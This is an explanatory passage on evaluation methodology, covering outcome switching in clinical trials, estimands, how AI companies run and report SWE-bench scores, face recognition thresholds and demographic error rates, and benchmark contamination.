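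The dates also weaken the case that registration caused the fall. Eighteen of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before 2000, the year the register opened to the public, so many of them probably registered after they had started. Low success rates are also common in very large trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that only 33 of 120 such trials favoured the new treatment on the primary outcome, though two in 25 is lower still. Registration probably accounts for some of the fall, but we can't tell from these figures how much.

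More direct evidence comes from *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019), which compared 389 trials with their register entries and found that 130 had changed a primary outcome. Most of the 130 had dropped the registered outcome or introduced a new one. Trials that had changed an outcome reported effects about 16% larger than the rest. The difference almost disappeared when Chen and colleagues left out trials with more than two treatment groups, so its size is uncertain.

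Among the 338 trials for which Chen and colleagues could calculate an effect, about 20% of those with purely commercial funding had changed a primary outcome, compared with 37% of those with public funding. This may be because regulators examine a drug company's trial plan closely, while an academic team may answer only to a journal. Academics' careers also benefit from positive results, so taking the measure out of vendors' control wouldn't remove the temptation to change it.

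### The COMPare project

A register is of little use unless somebody compares it with the published paper. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a trial-reporting guideline that allows researchers to change an outcome after the trial starts if they declare and explain the change in the paper. The COMPare team therefore counted a declared change as correct.

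The papers correctly reported 74 of the 97 primary outcomes specified in advance (76%). They reported only 55% of the secondary outcomes and added 365 outcomes without identifying them as new. The team sent a correction letter about each of the 58 trials with a discrepancy.

| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 27 of 28 | 20 | 0 |
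| *JAMA* | 13 | 18 of 22 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 24 of 34 | 20 | 16 |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 4 of 9 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 1 of 4 | 2 | 2 |

Many of the 58 trials had faults only in their secondary outcomes, and the team didn't judge whether any discrepancy changed a trial's conclusion. *Outcome Discrepancies and Selective Reporting*, an earlier check of 137 trials in leading journals, found discrepancies in primary outcomes in 18% of them. That is close to COMPare's finding that 13 of its 67 trials left out at least one primary outcome.

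The *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had the best record on primary outcomes, rejected every letter and said that interested readers could compare the documents themselves, though each comparison had taken the COMPare team between one and seven hours. *JAMA* considered errors in a register mainly the responsibility of the people who run it. Both journals said they lacked the space to report every planned outcome, although the papers in the study had added an average of more than five unplanned ones. The editors of *Annals* argued that plans can be wrong and that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". This is a fair defence of changing an outcome, but it doesn't justify leaving the change unreported.

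In a companion paper, also titled *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analysed replies from 20 research teams that had run the trials and judged that nearly all contained inaccurate or problematic statements. Some teams said that trials were hard work or that other issues mattered more. Others objected to how COMPare counted outcomes. For example, one team had measured depression and anxiety at several points over two years, and COMPare treated each time point as a separate outcome.

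The COMPare team was defending its own letters, so it was hardly a neutral judge of the replies. In a stronger reply, researchers who ran a trial of blood pressure drugs said they had fixed their outcomes before anyone learned which patients had received which treatment. If that is true, they couldn't have picked the outcome on which their preferred drug did best. But the trial had several conflicting lists of outcomes from around the same time, so the claim was hard for a reader to check.

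Outcome switching has continued. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes*, a 2024 study of digestive and liver disease trials, found a major discrepancy in 76 of 285. Registration makes switching visible, but it deters researchers only if an editor, regulator or buyer acts on what the register shows.

### Estimands

Two honest researchers can agree on the primary endpoint and still get different answers from the same trial. If the endpoint is weight after 72 weeks, for example, they have to decide how to count a patient who stops taking the pill in week 10 because it makes her sick.

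An estimand is an exact statement of the effect a trial aims to estimate. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes technical guidelines shared by drug regulators in many countries, set out the idea in its *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019). An estimand specifies the treatments under comparison, the patients, the endpoint and the summary figure, such as a difference in averages. It also specifies how to handle events after treatment starts that affect the measurement, such as stopping the drug, taking another one or dying. ICH describes five ways to handle these events.

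| Strategy | How it treats the patient who stopped in week 10 |
|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Use her weight at week 72, whatever she took |
| Hypothetical | Estimate what she would have weighed if she had kept taking the pill |
| Composite | Count stopping because of side effects as a failure |
| While on treatment | Use her weight only up to the point when she stopped |
| Principal stratum | Ask only about the kind of patient who could tolerate the pill |

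The choice of estimand can change the result noticeably. Wharton and colleagues (2025) reported a trial of orforglipron, a weight-loss pill made by Eli Lilly, in which a quarter of the 3,127 participants stopped treatment early. The trial plan defined two estimands in advance. The main one counted everyone, whether or not they kept taking their pills. By that measure, patients on the highest dose lost 11.2% of their weight, compared with 2.1% on placebo. The other estimated what would have happened if everyone had taken the pills as intended and used no prohibited weight-loss treatment, and it gave losses of 12.4% and 0.9%. The drug's advantage over placebo was therefore 9.1 percentage points by the main measure and 11.5 by the other.

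The journal article led with 11.2% weight loss. Eli Lilly's *Lilly's oral GLP-1, orforglipron, demonstrated meaningful weight loss and cardiometabolic improvements* (2025) put 12.4% in the line below its headline, though it also gave the lower figure and explained both. Both figures are legitimate, but a patient who expects to tolerate the pill may care more about the higher one, while an insurer paying for everyone who starts needs the lower one. Because the researchers defined both estimands beforehand and named one as primary, a reader can tell that the company chose to lead with the more flattering figure.

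ICH warns that changing the estimand during a trial can damage the trial's credibility. It also asks researchers to say whether they planned each analysis in advance, added it while the trial was blinded, or added it after seeing the results. That information would have settled much of the argument about the blood pressure trial. Journals have been slower to adopt estimands. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* reports that the experts who updated CONSORT could not agree to require them.

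### How AI companies run the same benchmark

AI companies usually publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and they often run the tests themselves. One of the best-known benchmarks has been SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from GitHub. A model has to change the code so that it passes automated tests. OpenAI and the SWE-bench team released the set in 2024, after software engineers had filtered out faulty problems from the original SWE-bench. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set, double its score on the original, which shows how much results can depend on the choice of problems.

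Companies have tested their models on different numbers of the 500 problems. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, while later Anthropic releases used the full set, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests, leaves out 16 problems that don't run reliably on its computers. Anthropic's 489 were likewise the problems compatible with its infrastructure, as Data Phoenix reported.

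These exclusions may be innocent, but they can change a score by more than the gap between competitors. A model that solves 358 of 477 problems scores 75%. On all 500, it would score 71.6% if it failed the 23 excluded problems and 76.2% if it solved them. In September 2026, the top three models in *SWE-bench Verified* by Vals AI, an independent tester that ran each of them with the same software, were less than one percentage point apart, at 97.0%, 96.4% and 96.2%.

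The number of trials also varies. A model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next, so companies average several runs. OpenAI used 4 for o3-mini and Google used 10 for Gemini 3. Anthropic used 5 for Claude Opus 4.5, 25 for Opus 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.7. Averaging more runs makes the result more precise without raising the expected score. If single runs typically vary by one percentage point, the average of 5 will typically be off by about 0.45 points and the average of 25 by 0.2. The danger is choosing the number after seeing some scores. In the rush before a launch, some runs may crash and staff may report only those that finished. An outsider can't distinguish this from discarding runs that scored badly.

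Picking the best of several attempts, by contrast, does raise the score. The technical review *Claude 3.5/3.7 Sonnet* reports that, on the same 489 problems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 63.7% in the simpler set-up and 70.3% when it made several attempts and a ranking step chose among them. Both measures are reasonable, but as with orforglipron, the vendor advertised the higher result, which was the headline on Anthropic's sales page *The best AI for developers*. A customer who doesn't run the extra attempts should expect something closer to 63.7%.

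Companies also give their models different tools. The software around a model, often called a scaffold or harness, lets it run commands and edit files, and passes the results back to it. Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a command line, a file editor and a planning tool, then dropped the planning tool for Claude 4. Google gave Gemini 3 a command line, file operations and a tool for submitting its answer.

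There is good reason for these differences, because developers train models to work with particular tools, and a test with unfamiliar ones may partly measure how badly the model and tools fit together. Anthropic pointed out that startups and open-source developers had greatly improved a single model's performance by optimising the scaffold. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) likewise treats the prompt format, settings and environment as part of what a test measures. A customer who buys the model with the vendor's own coding tool will want to know how well the combination works.

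A customer who plans to build something else on the model needs to see it compared with competitors using the same tools. SWE-bench has a leaderboard where every model uses the same simple agent. Its maintainers number each version of the agent and don't adjust it to raise scores. A vendor could report this score beside its preferred one, which would meet the objection about unfamiliar tools and still show how much the tools affect the score.

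A company may have good reason to change its evaluation method, either to adopt a better one or to correct a known mistake. OpenAI, for example, stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified because of faults in the test. But a company that changes its method can rerun its older models with the new one, or at least mark the old and new scores as not comparable. Otherwise customers may mistake a change in the test for progress in the model.

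Many companies describe their methods, but often incompletely. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) rated 20 evaluation reports on leading AI systems from 0 to 2 for how fully they covered each topic. The average was 1.15 for the test procedure, 0.35 for the evaluators' access and resources, and 0.15 for how the evaluators were selected and paid. Even a full description has limited value if it first appears alongside the score, because readers can't tell whether the company chose the method before or after it saw the results.

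Regulation doesn't yet specify how to evaluate models either. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but El Filali and Bedar note that the Act gives little guidance on what those are.

### What a pre-registered AI evaluation would specify

Pre-registering an evaluation would put its method on a dated public record before anyone ran the test. For a coding benchmark, the entry would need at least six items.

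| Item | What the entry would fix | What a vendor could otherwise do after seeing scores |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version and its reasoning settings | Report a stronger version than customers can buy |
| Tools | The scaffold version, prompts, tools, internet access and limits on time and cost | Report whichever scaffold did best |
| Number of trials | How many runs to average, and when to replace a failed run | Add runs until the average rises, or drop bad ones |
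| Grader | The automated tests, or the people or AI model judging the answers, with their instructions | Switch to a more lenient grader |
| Exclusions | Each problem left out and the reason | Drop problems the model failed |
| Main score | One figure, such as the average share of problems solved at the first attempt | Advertise the best of several attempts |

The entry would also need a rule for problems the model doesn't finish, equivalent to the rule for patients who stop taking a drug. Suppose a model solves 400 of 500 problems, fails 60 and runs out of time on 40. Its score is 80% if timeouts count as failures, but 87% if the evaluator excludes them. A sensible rule might count timeouts and refusals as failures, since a customer would get no answer either way, and allow a repeat run only when the evaluator's own computers had crashed. The evaluator could still depart from the plan for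 a good reason, provided it reported the reason and whether anyone had seen the scores before the change.

Medical journals could enforce registration by refusing to publish unregistered trials. AI vendors publish scores on their own websites, so large buyers or regulators would have to make them register their evaluations in advance.

Registration would also prove less in AI than in medicine. A drug company can't easily run a large trial in secret and then register it as new, because the trial takes years and involves hundreds of patients and doctors. An AI company that has the test problems can try many set-ups in private, then register the one that scored best. A dated entry is therefore convincing only if the vendor could not have run the test beforehand.

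## Setting the threshold: face recognition testing

An evaluation plan can fix the measure in advance without setting how good a result has to be. In face recognition, someone has to decide that whenever the software goes into use. The software produces a number rather than an answer of "same person" or "different person", and whoever installs it decides how high the number must be to count as a match.

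### Similarity scores and the two errors

A face recognition algorithm turns each photograph into a template, a list of numbers describing the face, and compares two templates to get a similarity score. Vendors choose their own scales. According to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, some run from 0 to 1, others from 0 to 100 or from 300 to 10,000, and no score should be read as the probability of a match. A buyer therefore cannot use a threshold of 80 in one product to interpret a threshold of 80 in another, and the meaning of either may change when the vendor updates the software.

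Suppose an office tests a face recognition door with 1,000 attempts by its staff and 1,000 by strangers carrying a staff member's badge.

| Threshold | Staff turned away | Strangers let in |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5 | 40 |
| 70 | 20 | 8 |
| 80 | 80 | 1 |

Moving the threshold from 60 to 80 cuts the false match rate from 4% to 0.1% and raises the false non-match rate from 0.5% to 8%. Only a better algorithm or better photographs can lower both rates at once. A gym might choose 60 and a bank 80, and neither would be misusing the product. Grother (2026) writes in *Face Recognition* that the system owner sets the threshold "to implement a policy".

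Vendors score matches on different scales, so NIST finds the threshold at which each algorithm reaches the same false match rate, then reports how many true matches each one misses at that threshold. The default rate in its one-to-one test is one in a million, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. Apple claims about the same rate for Face ID, which unlocks its phones. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that in March 2026 the best algorithm, set to that rate, missed about one true match in 500 when it compared mugshots. It missed about one in 30 when it had to find a person photographed at a kiosk among visa photographs, so a threshold that works well on one kind of image can work badly on another.

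### From one comparison to a billion

Unlocking a phone takes one comparison. Searching for a face in a gallery, such as a police watchlist, takes one for every person enrolled, and each is another chance of a false match. If the false match rate is *f* and the gallery holds *N* people, the chance that a search for someone who isn't in it produces at least one false match is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

which is close to *N* × *f* when that product is small. At a rate of one in a million and a gallery of 10,000, it is about 1%.

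Suppose cameras at a railway station compare each of 100,000 passers-by with a watchlist of 10,000 people, making one billion comparisons. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, the system produces 100,000 false alerts. At 1 in a million, it produces 1,000. Even at the lower rate, if ten people on the watchlist were in the crowd and the system flagged them all, staff would see 100 false alerts for every true one.

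The results change again if the algorithm falsely matches some people more often than others. Suppose that, at the stricter setting, one tenth of passers-by have a false match rate ten times higher than everyone else's.

| Group | Passers-by | False match rate | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people | 90,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 900 |
| The group with the higher rate | 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |
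| Total | 100,000 | | 1,900 |

About 53% of the false alerts fall on a tenth of the crowd. Someone in that group has roughly a 10% chance of a false alert on one trip through the station, compared with 1% for everyone else.

The example assumes that the cameras check each passer-by once, that comparisons are independent, and that every false match counts as a separate alert, even when one person triggers several. At the looser setting, the 100,000 alerts would fall on about 63,000 passers-by. The example also assumes that a search consists of separate one-to-one comparisons. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* uses the same model and says that most search algorithms work this way, but a significant minority don't. Some of those adjust their scores so that a bigger gallery doesn't produce more false alerts, and the formula fails for them.

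The example also leaves out who is on the watchlist, which can matter as much as the algorithm. Algorithms tend to mistake people for others of similar age, sex and origin. Suppose an algorithm makes false matches only within a group, at a rate of one in a million comparisons for every group. If 8,000 of the 10,000 people on the watchlist belong to one group, each passer-by from that group has a 0.8% chance of a false alert. If the other 2,000 belong to a second group, its members have a 0.2% chance. The operator's watchlist has made people in the first group four times as likely to face a false alert, even though the algorithm has the same error rate for both groups.

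### NIST's 2019 study of demographic differences

In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) studied how unequal real algorithms are across demographic groups. They ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images came from American government files: police mugshots, photographs from applications for immigration benefits, visa photographs, and lower-quality pictures taken at border crossings. The mugshot files recorded race. For the other sets, the researchers used country of birth as a stand-in for race and kept to 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

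The testers applied one fixed threshold per algorithm to everyone, and this choice changes the results. Most academic studies had compared groups at equal false match rates, in effect giving each group its own threshold, and then looked only at missed matches. A working system usually can't adjust its threshold for each person. If its scores run higher for one group, that group gets more false matches and may get fewer misses, so a study that equalises false match rates removes a difference it should measure.

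Most of the algorithms had different error rates for different groups. False match rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while rates of missed matches usually varied by a factor of less than 3. In the application photographs, false matches were most common among people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and least common among Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms developed in China did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that the faces in the training data affect accuracy. Women had two to five times as many false matches as men, and children and old people had more than middle-aged people.

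Missed matches followed a different pattern, which varied with the photographs. In mugshots they were lowest for Black people, but in the lower-quality border photographs they were generally higher for people born in Africa and the Caribbean. A group could therefore rank best or worst depending on which error and which photographs the tester chose.

A few search algorithms, including one from the French company Idemia, showed no detectable difference in false alerts. Grother and colleagues refused to average across algorithms because a customer normally uses only one, and compared doing so to averaging the temperatures of Montreal and Miami. They did not try to explain the differences, and they did not test images from the internet or surveillance cameras.

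Critics and defenders of the technology could both quote the study. *The Critics Were Wrong*, a report from the Washington think tank ITIF, concluded that the most accurate algorithms showed no significant demographic bias. Its evidence included 17 of the best one-to-one algorithms, which missed at most 0.49% of true matches for Black women and 0.85% for white men. Those figures measure missed matches, where NIST had found smaller demographic differences than in false matches. They are reassuring for a traveller who wants the passport gate to open, but they don't measure how likely a camera is to mistake a passer-by for someone else.

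NIST had not said which reading was right, because it had no agreed limit to apply. Grother and colleagues wrote that the degree of tolerable difference "has never been formally specified in any biometric application".

### Attempts to put unequal error in one number

A buyer comparing dozens of algorithms can hardly read the 1,200 pages of charts that came with the 2019 study. In 2022 NIST published a draft report, *Summarizing Demographic Differentials* (NISTIR 8429), on how to reduce those charts to a single number. NIST considered several measures and found none ideal, according to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*.

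A hypothetical comparison shows the difficulty. Algorithm P has false match rates of 1, 1, 1 and 16 per million for four groups, while algorithm Q has a rate of 50 per million for all four. Both miss the same share of true matches in every group.

| Measure | How it works | P | Q | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness Discrepancy Rate (1 is best) | Takes the largest gap in each error rate, weights the two gaps and subtracts them from 1 | 0.99999 | 1 | Gaps in false matches, which are tiny beside gaps in missed matches |
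| Inequity Rate (1 is best) | Divides the worst group's rate by the best group's for each error, then combines the two ratios | 4 | 1 | The groups in between; one very low rate can make an algorithm look bad |
| Worst rate over geometric mean (1 is best) | Divides the worst group's rate by a kind of average of all the rates | 8 | 1 | Which group is worst off, and how high the rates are |
| Gini coefficient (0 is best) | Measures the spread of the rates, as economists do with incomes | 0.79 | 0 | Differences inside any group that the tester has merged |

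Every measure of equality ranks Q ahead of P, even though P's worst-treated group has about a third as many false matches as any group has under Q. These measures don't show whether errors are rare, so a buyer can safely use them only alongside the error rates.

*Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms* (Howard, Laird and colleagues, 2022) tested three such measures on error rates for 126 algorithms from NIST's 2019 study. With both errors weighted equally, over 95% of the Fairness Discrepancy Rates fell between 0.9 and 1, so almost every algorithm looked fair. The gap in false matches made up less than half of the typical algorithm's penalty until its weight reached 0.99. A regulator who set the weight at 0.9 to prioritize false matches would still have ranked algorithms mainly by missed matches. The Inequity Rate, which NIST scientists had proposed, avoids that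 problem, but it has no upper limit and can't be calculated if any group has no errors.

Howard and colleagues preferred a measure based on the Gini coefficient, and explained how it could be manipulated. Error counts of 5, 5 and 10 in three groups give a coefficient of 0.25. Merging the first two groups changes the counts to 10 and 10, and the coefficient falls to 0. Whoever defines the groups can therefore make an unfair algorithm look fair, so Howard and colleagues wanted testers to publish the groups they used.

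They also showed how to compare algorithms without relying on a single number. They plotted overall missed matches against unfairness and discarded every algorithm that another one beat on both, which left 9 of the 126. Among the better performers, the remaining options ranged from an algorithm that missed about 0.22% of true matches and scored 0.54 for unfairness to one that missed 0.38% and scored 0.37. The buyer can then choose among the nine by deciding how much unfairness to accept in exchange for fewer missed matches.

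In its draft, NIST favoured dividing the worst group's error rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. An international standard, ISO/IEC 19795-10, has since made both this ratio and the Gini coefficient mandatory. In the results available in 2022, Biometric Update found that the ratio was mostly between 1 and 2 for missed matches but ranged from about 6 to over 300 for false matches. One vendor, Corsight AI, scored 1.01 for missed matches and 20.63 for false matches, which means its worst-off group's false match rate was more than twenty times the geometric mean. Its privacy chief called the results a step towards "countering claims that bias is damaging the effectiveness of facial recognition technology".

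### NIST's current results

The one-to-one table in NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, last updated in March 2025, gives several summaries for each algorithm side by side: the lowest and highest false match rates for any group, five measures of how unequal the rates are, and five ratios between particular groups. The Federation of American Scientists worked out these ratios from the results. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to give an overall false match rate of 0.00003, or about 1 in 33,000.

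| False match rates compared | Algorithms | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| West African women over 65 and Eastern European men aged 35–50 | Most accurate | 358 |
| People born in West Africa and in Eastern Europe | Most accurate | 17 |
| People born in West Africa and in Eastern Europe | Average of the top ten | 23 |
| Women and men | Average of the top ten | 4.6 |
| People over 65 and people aged 20–35 | Average of the top ten | 2.9 |

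The ratio of 358 comes from false match rates of about 1 in 50 for the older West African women and 1 in 15,000 for the Eastern European men. Even the men's rate is above the overall 1 in 33,000, probably because the table compares only people of the same sex, age group and region, who look more alike than strangers picked at random. An earlier government study of a leading commercial algorithm found that pairing people this way raised the false match rate about a hundredfold. A vendor's quoted rate for random pairs may therefore be accurate, but it comes from a much easier test.

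More recent figures, which Grother presented in June 2026, show the same pattern within a single algorithm. Among men aged 20 to 35, it wrongly matched about 1 in 24,000 pairs of Poles, 1 in 3,700 pairs of Indians and 1 in 1,550 pairs of Ghanaians, all at the same threshold. An operator who chose that threshold would in practice get a different level of security for each group.

The ratios should be read with caution. A narrow group such as West African women over 65 supplies fewer photographs, so its rate is less certain, and dividing one uncertain rate by another adds to the uncertainty. Differences in cameras between countries can also distort the ratios, and if an official has filed one person's photograph under two names, a correct match will count as a false one. The chief scientist of a leading vendor told the Federation's researchers that, in practice, racial groups differed by a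 factor of about 1.5. He has a commercial interest, but he also has access to data from working systems, which outsiders rarely see.

In searches, false alert rates also depend on who is in the gallery. In one of NIST's examples from December 2025, East Asian women triggered false alerts about 200 times as often as Eastern European women. NIST's gallery contains 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European women, so if nearly all the false matches were within groups, the gallery alone would account for a factor of 3.4, and the algorithm's underlying rates would differ by a factor of about 60. In another example, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women, so a buyer who cares about these disparities can do much better than average. NIST warns that these figures are good for comparing algorithms on its own gallery but don't carry over to other galleries.

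Vendors quote whichever test results suit them. Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms* reports the company's claim to be more than twice as fair as the 20 most accurate competitors. *A Critical Choice*, a page from another vendor, Paravision, argues that the highest false match rate for any group is the "particularly critical" figure. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) advertised first place in most of NIST's search tests, including one on a gallery of 12 million people, and a "Top Tier in Fairness". A buyer can learn from a high rank that other products are worse, but nobody has said how fair a product must be to be acceptable.

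### Amazon Rekognition and the default setting

In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's face recognition service, Rekognition, to compare members of Congress with a collection of mugshots. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the service matched 28 of them to other people, and a disproportionate number of the 28 were people of colour. The ACLU had left the confidence threshold at its default of 80%.

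Amazon replied that 80% was suitable for finding celebrities on social media and that its documentation recommended 99% for police work. It also suggested that the mugshots might have included a disproportionate number of people of colour, which would have made false matches more likely for members of Congress who looked like them. The ACLU answered that a product with an inaccurate default and little guidance was itself dangerous.

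Amazon had a point about the mugshots, as the watchlist example shows, and about the threshold, since a test at 80% can't show what happens at 99%. But the ACLU was testing what a busy police department would get if it changed nothing, and Amazon had chosen the default. An officer could also easily take "99%" to mean that one match in a hundred is wrong, when the number of wrong matches depends on the photographs and the size of the gallery. Amazon could have settled much of the argument by stating both error rates at 99% for a gallery of a given size.

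Academic audits from the same period added to the confusion. The best known, *Gender Shades* (2018), found that commercial software was much worse at telling the sex of dark-skinned women than of light-skinned men. It didn't test whether software could recognise a particular person. Guessing someone's sex takes a different kind of algorithm, which analyses one photograph without comparing it to others. Grother and colleagues complained that people had widely cited two such audits as evidence against face recognition. They were right about the difference, though their own study then found large inequalities in face recognition too. Microsoft had no pass mark to meet, but after the outside audits published an embarrassing number, it quickly improved its results for Black women by balancing its training data.

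### Wrongful arrests

By March 2026 the Federation of American Scientists had counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States that involved a mistaken face recognition match. Most of those arrested were Black. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail for an assault he hadn't committed, after software suggested him as a match for a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. Police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although video showed that the carjacker wasn't pregnant.

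A stricter threshold might not have helped, because police investigators often use none. In what NIST calls investigation mode, the software returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, perhaps 50, however low their scores. Every search for someone who isn't in the gallery therefore produces false candidates, and the person reviewing them has to rule them out. Grother and colleagues reasoned that unequal false match rates are immaterial here, since the list is the same length for everyone. But if scores run higher for some groups, a reviewer may see a more convincing score beside an innocent person's face.

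Human reviewers are a weak safeguard. They struggle with the same difficult photographs as the software, and people recognise faces of their own race more accurately than others. Police arrested Robert Williams over a theft from a shop, although nobody had seen the thief. They had shown a poor surveillance video to an employee of the shop's insurance company, who picked Williams out of a set of photographs, and they didn't check his alibi. Under New York police rules, a possible match can't justify an arrest by itself. But officers there arrested Trevis Williams after the victim chose him from a photo line-up, even though he was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had first described.

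Nine cases aren't enough to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many wrongful arrests went undocumented, and the same technology contributed to 2,878 arrests in New York in its first five years there. But nobody could have predicted these failures from NIST's figures. Its large tests use photographs taken for official purposes, and its scores measure only the matching, not what a detective then does with a match.

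### Rite Aid

The case of the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid is closer to the watchlist example. From 2012 to 2020 the company used face recognition in its shops to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. Because of false matches, staff followed customers, told some to leave, called the police on others and searched an 11-year-old girl. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, found that the system had produced thousands of false matches. In December 2023 the FTC banned Rite Aid from using face recognition in its shops for five years.

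The FTC's complaint was largely about Rite Aid's choices. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, the company had not tested the system's accuracy before or after installing it, enforced standards for photo quality, or properly trained the employees who acted on the alerts. It had installed the system mainly in neighbourhoods where most people weren't white, and false matches were more common in shops serving mostly Black and Asian communities.

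The regulator defined failure only three years after Rite Aid had stopped using the system. Customers had never been able to set a threshold or see one. Rite Aid paid for the system, but its customers suffered the false alerts, so the company had little reason to count them.

### Should the evaluator set a pass mark?

NIST deliberately does not set a pass mark. Grother, a computer scientist there, says its benchmarks measure absolute and relative performance and are not certification. There is a good case for this. Users fear different errors, so a single pass mark would be wrong for some of them. It would also soon be out of date, since NIST has found over several decades that error rates fall by about half every two years. Vendors have voluntarily submitted more than 350 algorithms to the one-to-one test alone, and some might stay away if NIST could fail them.

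A measurement laboratory also has no mandate to decide how many innocent people a station may stop to find one wanted person, because that is a political decision.

Yet an evaluator that publishes error rates still isn't neutral. NIST has to measure at some threshold, and in one part of the 2019 study it set the threshold by the false alert rate for one group, "arbitrarily, white males". It also has to list the results in some order. Grother and colleagues acknowledged that their tests had mainly given vendors an incentive to reduce missed matches overall, and planned to report results in a way that would push vendors towards equal false match rates across groups. That seems to have had some effect. The chief scientist who gave the lower estimate of racial differences also said NIST's results had helped his company find and reduce some of them. But other leading companies' algorithms became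 more accurate overall while the ratio of error rates between groups stayed the same or grew.

The stronger objection is that leaving the threshold to deployers assumes they will choose it carefully. Rite Aid didn't, and a buyer who keeps the vendor's default has let the vendor choose. A bank that sets its threshold too low will lose money and notice, but a shop or a police force can go on making false matches because other people bear the harm.

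NIST does test fingerprint software against a pass mark. Its *Minutiae Interoperability Exchange (MINEX) III* checks whether the software complies with the rules for the identity cards that American federal employees carry. NIST's *Ongoing MINEX Evaluation Results* gives the limit for an earlier version of the test as a false non-match rate below 1% at a false match rate of 1%. To be 95% sure that the true rate was under that limit, NIST needed a measured rate below 0.954% over 125,000 genuine comparisons. A pass mark works there because all the cards serve one purpose and one government answers for the consequences.

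Face recognition could follow that example one use at a time, with a legislature or regulator setting the limit and NIST measuring against it. Suppose the law capped every passer-by's chance of a false alert at 1 in 1,000, whatever their group. With 10,000 people on the station's watchlist, the worst-off group's false match rate could be no higher than 1 in 10 million. In the invented example it is 1 in 100,000. The operator would have to raise the threshold until false matches fell a hundredfold, buy a better algorithm, or cut the watchlist to 100 names. Raising the threshold would let more wanted people walk past undetected, and NIST could use its tests to estimate roughly how many before the legislature voted.

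## Holding the test material and running the test

A legal limit on false alerts would mean little if vendors could train their algorithms on the photographs NIST uses to check compliance. AI researchers call this problem contamination, where test items end up in a model's training data and the model recalls answers it should have had to work out. This can happen without cheating, because companies train models on text from much of the internet, where people post test questions, often with the answers.

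Suppose a model could honestly solve a share *p* of the items and has memorised the answers to a share *c*, picked at random. Its expected score is

*p* + *c*(1 − *p*)

A model that could solve 60% of 500 problems without having seen them scores 68% if it has memorised the answers to 100. A weaker model that could solve only half scores higher, at 70%, if it has memorised 200.

### Three arrangements

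NIST, the crash-test programmes and the FDA protect their tests in different ways.

| | Face recognition (NIST) | Crash ratings | Drug trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the vendor sees beforehand | The test plan and the kinds of photograph, but not the photographs | The whole protocol | Everything except, in a blinded trial, which patients are on the drug |
| What the vendor chooses | Which algorithm to submit | The design of the car, but not which car the tester buys | The hospitals, the patients and the comparison treatment, subject to the FDA's judgement |
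| What the vendor can repeat | One official test every four months | Any number of crashes in its own laboratory | The whole trial, though the first one stays on the register |
| Whether the vendor can stay out | Yes | Not if the tester buys the car | Not if it wants to sell the drug |

Secrecy matters most where a vendor can pass the test without improving the product. For example, a model that has memorised the answer to a maths problem is no better at maths. But a carmaker that crushes roofs in its own laboratory until one holds has built a stronger roof, so IIHS could safely publish its protocol. The bigger danger was that a carmaker would supply a specially strengthened car for the test, and IIHS avoided this by buying its test cars from dealers.

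In a drug trial the company recruits the hospitals and collects the data, so the FDA has to look for errors and fraud afterwards. Its inspectors can visit hospitals and compare patients' records with the figures the company submitted. Blinding also helps, because doctors who don't know which patients are on the drug can't easily favour it. The inspections work because a trial leaves records with many people outside the company. An AI company that tests a model on its own computers may hold the only records of the test.

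### How NIST tests a face recognition algorithm

A developer must first sign a paper agreement. Under NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2021), nobody can take part anonymously, and NIST publishes every result under the developer's name. A developer can withdraw without leaving a record only until NIST receives its software, so it can't wait to see its score before deciding. According to Grother and colleagues, NIST also rejects applicants who write from a Gmail address or have no real web presence, which should make it harder for one company to enter under several names.

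The developer then sends NIST its algorithm as encrypted, compiled software. This lets NIST run the test without seeing the source code or showing the developer the test material. NIST promises to use the software only for the test and not to pass it on without permission.

The test itself has five stages, and NIST completes each one before it begins the next:

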